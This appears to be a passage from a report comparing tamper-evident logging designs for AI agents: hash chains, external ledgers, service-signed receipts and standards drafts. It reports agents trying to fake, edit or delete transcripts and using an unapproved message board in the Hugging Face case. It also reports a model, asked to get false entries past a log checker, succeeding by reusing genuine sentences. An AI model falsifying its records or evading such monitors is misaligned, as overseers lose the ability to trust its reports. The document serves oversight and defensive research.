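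Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions to measure what each layer of protection adds. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those to the last entry, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. Taking a joint fingerprint of every 100 events exposed those as well.

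Neither layer detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so each person's check succeeds. The researchers detected the fork at all ten positions when they compared the second version with fingerprints of the first, which an operator would have published on a blockchain.

### The Hearsay experiment

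Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the record is false from the start. The harness around a model normally writes the record of a run. The researchers modified one harness, the coding assistant aider, to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it recorded the model as saying that all the software tests had passed, which the model had never said.

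A hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. A program compared the two records and flagged all 28 runs. It counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in aider's record as an invention.

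This was an easy test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They then altered records from runs with other models and had the program check each altered record without access to the original.

| Set of records | Alterations found | False alarms on untouched records |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, some exceptions added after seeing the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exceptions named beforehand |
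| Three harnesses, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second row is the better evidence. The exceptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and someone who adds them after seeing the data can make false alarms disappear.

Dai and colleagues also gave the rules to a model and asked it to get false entries past the check. It never succeeded with newly written text, but it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

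Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than checking it against a second record. When people read the records in groups of three, the majority correctly flagged 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. One of the AI models given the same task correctly flagged 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

The ledger also exposed a gap that nobody had planted. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. An operator could hand over an incomplete log in good faith, so a missing entry is weak evidence of a cover-up.

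A harness could also pass false information to the model, and a ledger of their messages would then contain the same false information. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The ledger's separate record of processes still held the failure codes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

The tasks were limited to coding jobs of at most seven minutes. The experiment also assumes that the operator is honest, which is a more serious limitation for judging operators. The ledger protects against bad agent software, but whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues therefore compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which an operator cannot edit, and every call matched exactly. This check works only if the provider still has the copies, and providers often delete them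 within weeks.

Operators rarely have a log that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps one.

### Five designs compared

Two more designs take different approaches. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), services sign receipts for what they receive from an agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes putting fingerprints of selected messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain.

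| Design | Who writes the record | When it becomes hard to change | Measured cost | Tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording software run by the operator | When the operator publishes a fingerprint, for example every 100 events | 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event | Exposed all four kinds of tampering, in artificial logs |
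| NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Capture software run by the operator | When the system signs and timestamps the record of a run | About 76 kilobytes per run, with no clear slowdown | Exposed all three kinds tried |
| Black box, by Brömme | The operator's software | When the blockchain includes the fingerprint | None | None, as the design is untested |
| Notarized Agents, by Figuera | The service that receives the agent's request | When a public log accepts the receipt | 0.45 thousandths of a second and 467 bytes per request, using a mock log | None, only a security argument |
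| Auditable Agents, by Nian and colleagues | A gate between the agent and its tools | As the gate checks an action, before it runs | 8.3 thousandths of a second per action | None in the main results |

These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the designs. They do show that recording takes very little time compared with the seconds a model often needs to respond.

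Nian and colleagues' gate can also refuse actions or send them to a person for approval. It blocked all 48 attacks its developers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Because the gate acts before the tool runs, a signed log entry already exists if the agent then wrecks its own machine, but the operator must have copied the entry elsewhere for it to survive.

NovaFabric's evaluation provides the most information about missing entries. Its developer listed the kinds of evidence that each of ten test scenarios should produce and found that, on average, 65% were present. Some of the missing kinds are ones NovaFabric can't capture yet, so the result doesn't mean that 35% of events were lost. NovaFabric recorded every model call that the scenarios required.

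But in an earlier version, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every run, and no error appeared. In a later trial, the server confirmed 41,774 uploads without writing any of them to its database. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed both faults. An operator relying on the earlier version could have sincerely told the public that the log contained no human approval, when the software had failed to record one.

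Only Figuera's design has the service that receives the agent's request, rather than the operator, write the record. The agent presents an access token that contains the public key of the agent's owner. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and fingerprints of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. If Railway had worked this way, it would have signed a receipt for the PocketOS deletion, and neither the agent nor PocketOS could have forged that receipt.

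Receipts have gaps too. An agent that damages files on its own machine calls no outside service, so nobody issues a receipt. A service could collude with the operator. Whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Receipts also cover only what the agent did, not whether the operator told it to.

The bigger problem is that services have no particular reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

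### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face case

Brömme presents the black box partly as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. He reports that METR found agents tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts and had limited success in faking records of tool calls.

If software outside the agents' reach had published a fingerprint of each transcript every few minutes, METR could have identified any transcript that changed afterwards. METR could have recovered the original only if OpenAI had also kept a copy that the agents couldn't alter, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text.

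A fake entry already in the transcript when it was fingerprinted would have been preserved as if it were genuine. To catch it, investigators would need a separate record of the commands that ran, like the second half of the Hearsay ledger. The agents' improvised message board poses a similar problem, because a recorder that covered only approved channels would have missed it.

Published fingerprints would have constrained OpenAI too. With a chain covering the whole summer, METR could have checked whether anything was missing from the period it was allowed to examine. It would still have had no right to examine the weeks outside that period, and most of the questions about OpenAI's staff concern those weeks.

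### Privacy, cost and several providers

A complete log of an email agent contains other people's messages, so operators have good reasons not to publish one. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An operator can then reveal three events out of a thousand, and an outsider can check that those three are unaltered. The operator can also pick the three most flattering events. But the time and tool name in each entry are unencrypted, so the outsider can see which other events to ask for.

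Selective disclosure fails if someone obtains the key for a whole batch of events, such as by subpoena, because that key opens all of them. NovaFabric instead removes passwords and similar secrets and signs a note of where it removed them. The note doesn't prove that the software found every secret.

Storage and fees are a weaker excuse for having no log. MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours. Even if it had taken one action every second, or 212,400 actions in all, the Flight Recorder would have produced only about 109 megabytes. Publishing a fingerprint every 100 events would have cost roughly $5 on a cheap secondary blockchain, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, and about $14,600 on Ethereum's main network. The ledger in the Hearsay experiment was bulkier, at 2.8 times the size of the records it checked, although the researchers think 1.1 times would be enough.

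An agent that switches between model providers, as MJ Rathbun did, is harder to check because its operator could fail to mention one. Software placed between the agent and all its providers would record all the traffic, but it would belong to the operator. Receipts from a service such as GitHub don't depend on which model the agent used, though they cover only what happened on that service.

### Anonymous operators and deletion

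Most of these designs fail if the operator deletes the log. A fingerprint on a blockchain survives the deletion, but it then proves only that a log once existed. An operator can also delay publishing fingerprints until they know whether anything embarrassing has happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that someone watch for irregular gaps, but nobody is likely to do that for an unknown hobbyist.

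Anonymity adds another difficulty, because outsiders have to know which blockchain account belongs to which agent. The operator has to announce this before an incident. An operator who waits until afterward can choose what to announce, or announce nothing.

Figuera designed the receipts to protect an agent's owner from a dishonest company running the agent. A hobbyist usually both owns and runs the agent, and could make every receipt permanently unreadable by deleting one private key. Anyone with the agent's access token could still see which services had issued receipts, but not what the agent had done there.

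Nian and colleagues describe a method that partly makes up for lost logs by hiding statistical signals in the text as a model writes it. In tests with several agents, the signals correctly identified the author of 82% to 87% of the text. This fell to 22% to 24% when the testers removed all the agents' identifiers. The method works only if someone built in the signals beforehand, and it can't recover an operator's instructions.

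An operator who wants people to believe them later has a practical option, which is to send a copy of the log to somebody else while the agent is running. An operator who would rather be able to deny what happened has no technical reason to do this, and only a platform or a law could require it.

### Standards for agent logs

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is probably the closest to completion. By 2025 it had reached the formal draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. But in autumn 2026, Zhao still listed logging among the subjects on which standards bodies were drafting guidance.

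The drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, are at an earlier stage. One of its working groups has adopted AIMS, a draft on authorising agents, which states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao cites version 00, the first in the series. An Internet-Draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

Another IETF draft defines an audit format for agents with a hash chain and optional signatures. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it includes no external anchoring or evaluation. Two more drafts define signed receipts, but Figuera notes that the signer is a gateway or proxy, typically on the operator's side, not the service that received the request. The IETF's SCITT working group is standardising receipts for public logs in general, but as of May 2026, none of its own drafts applied them to agents.

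Complying with these standards may not be enough to settle a dispute. AIMS lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action the agent requested. But as Zhao points out, the list leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.
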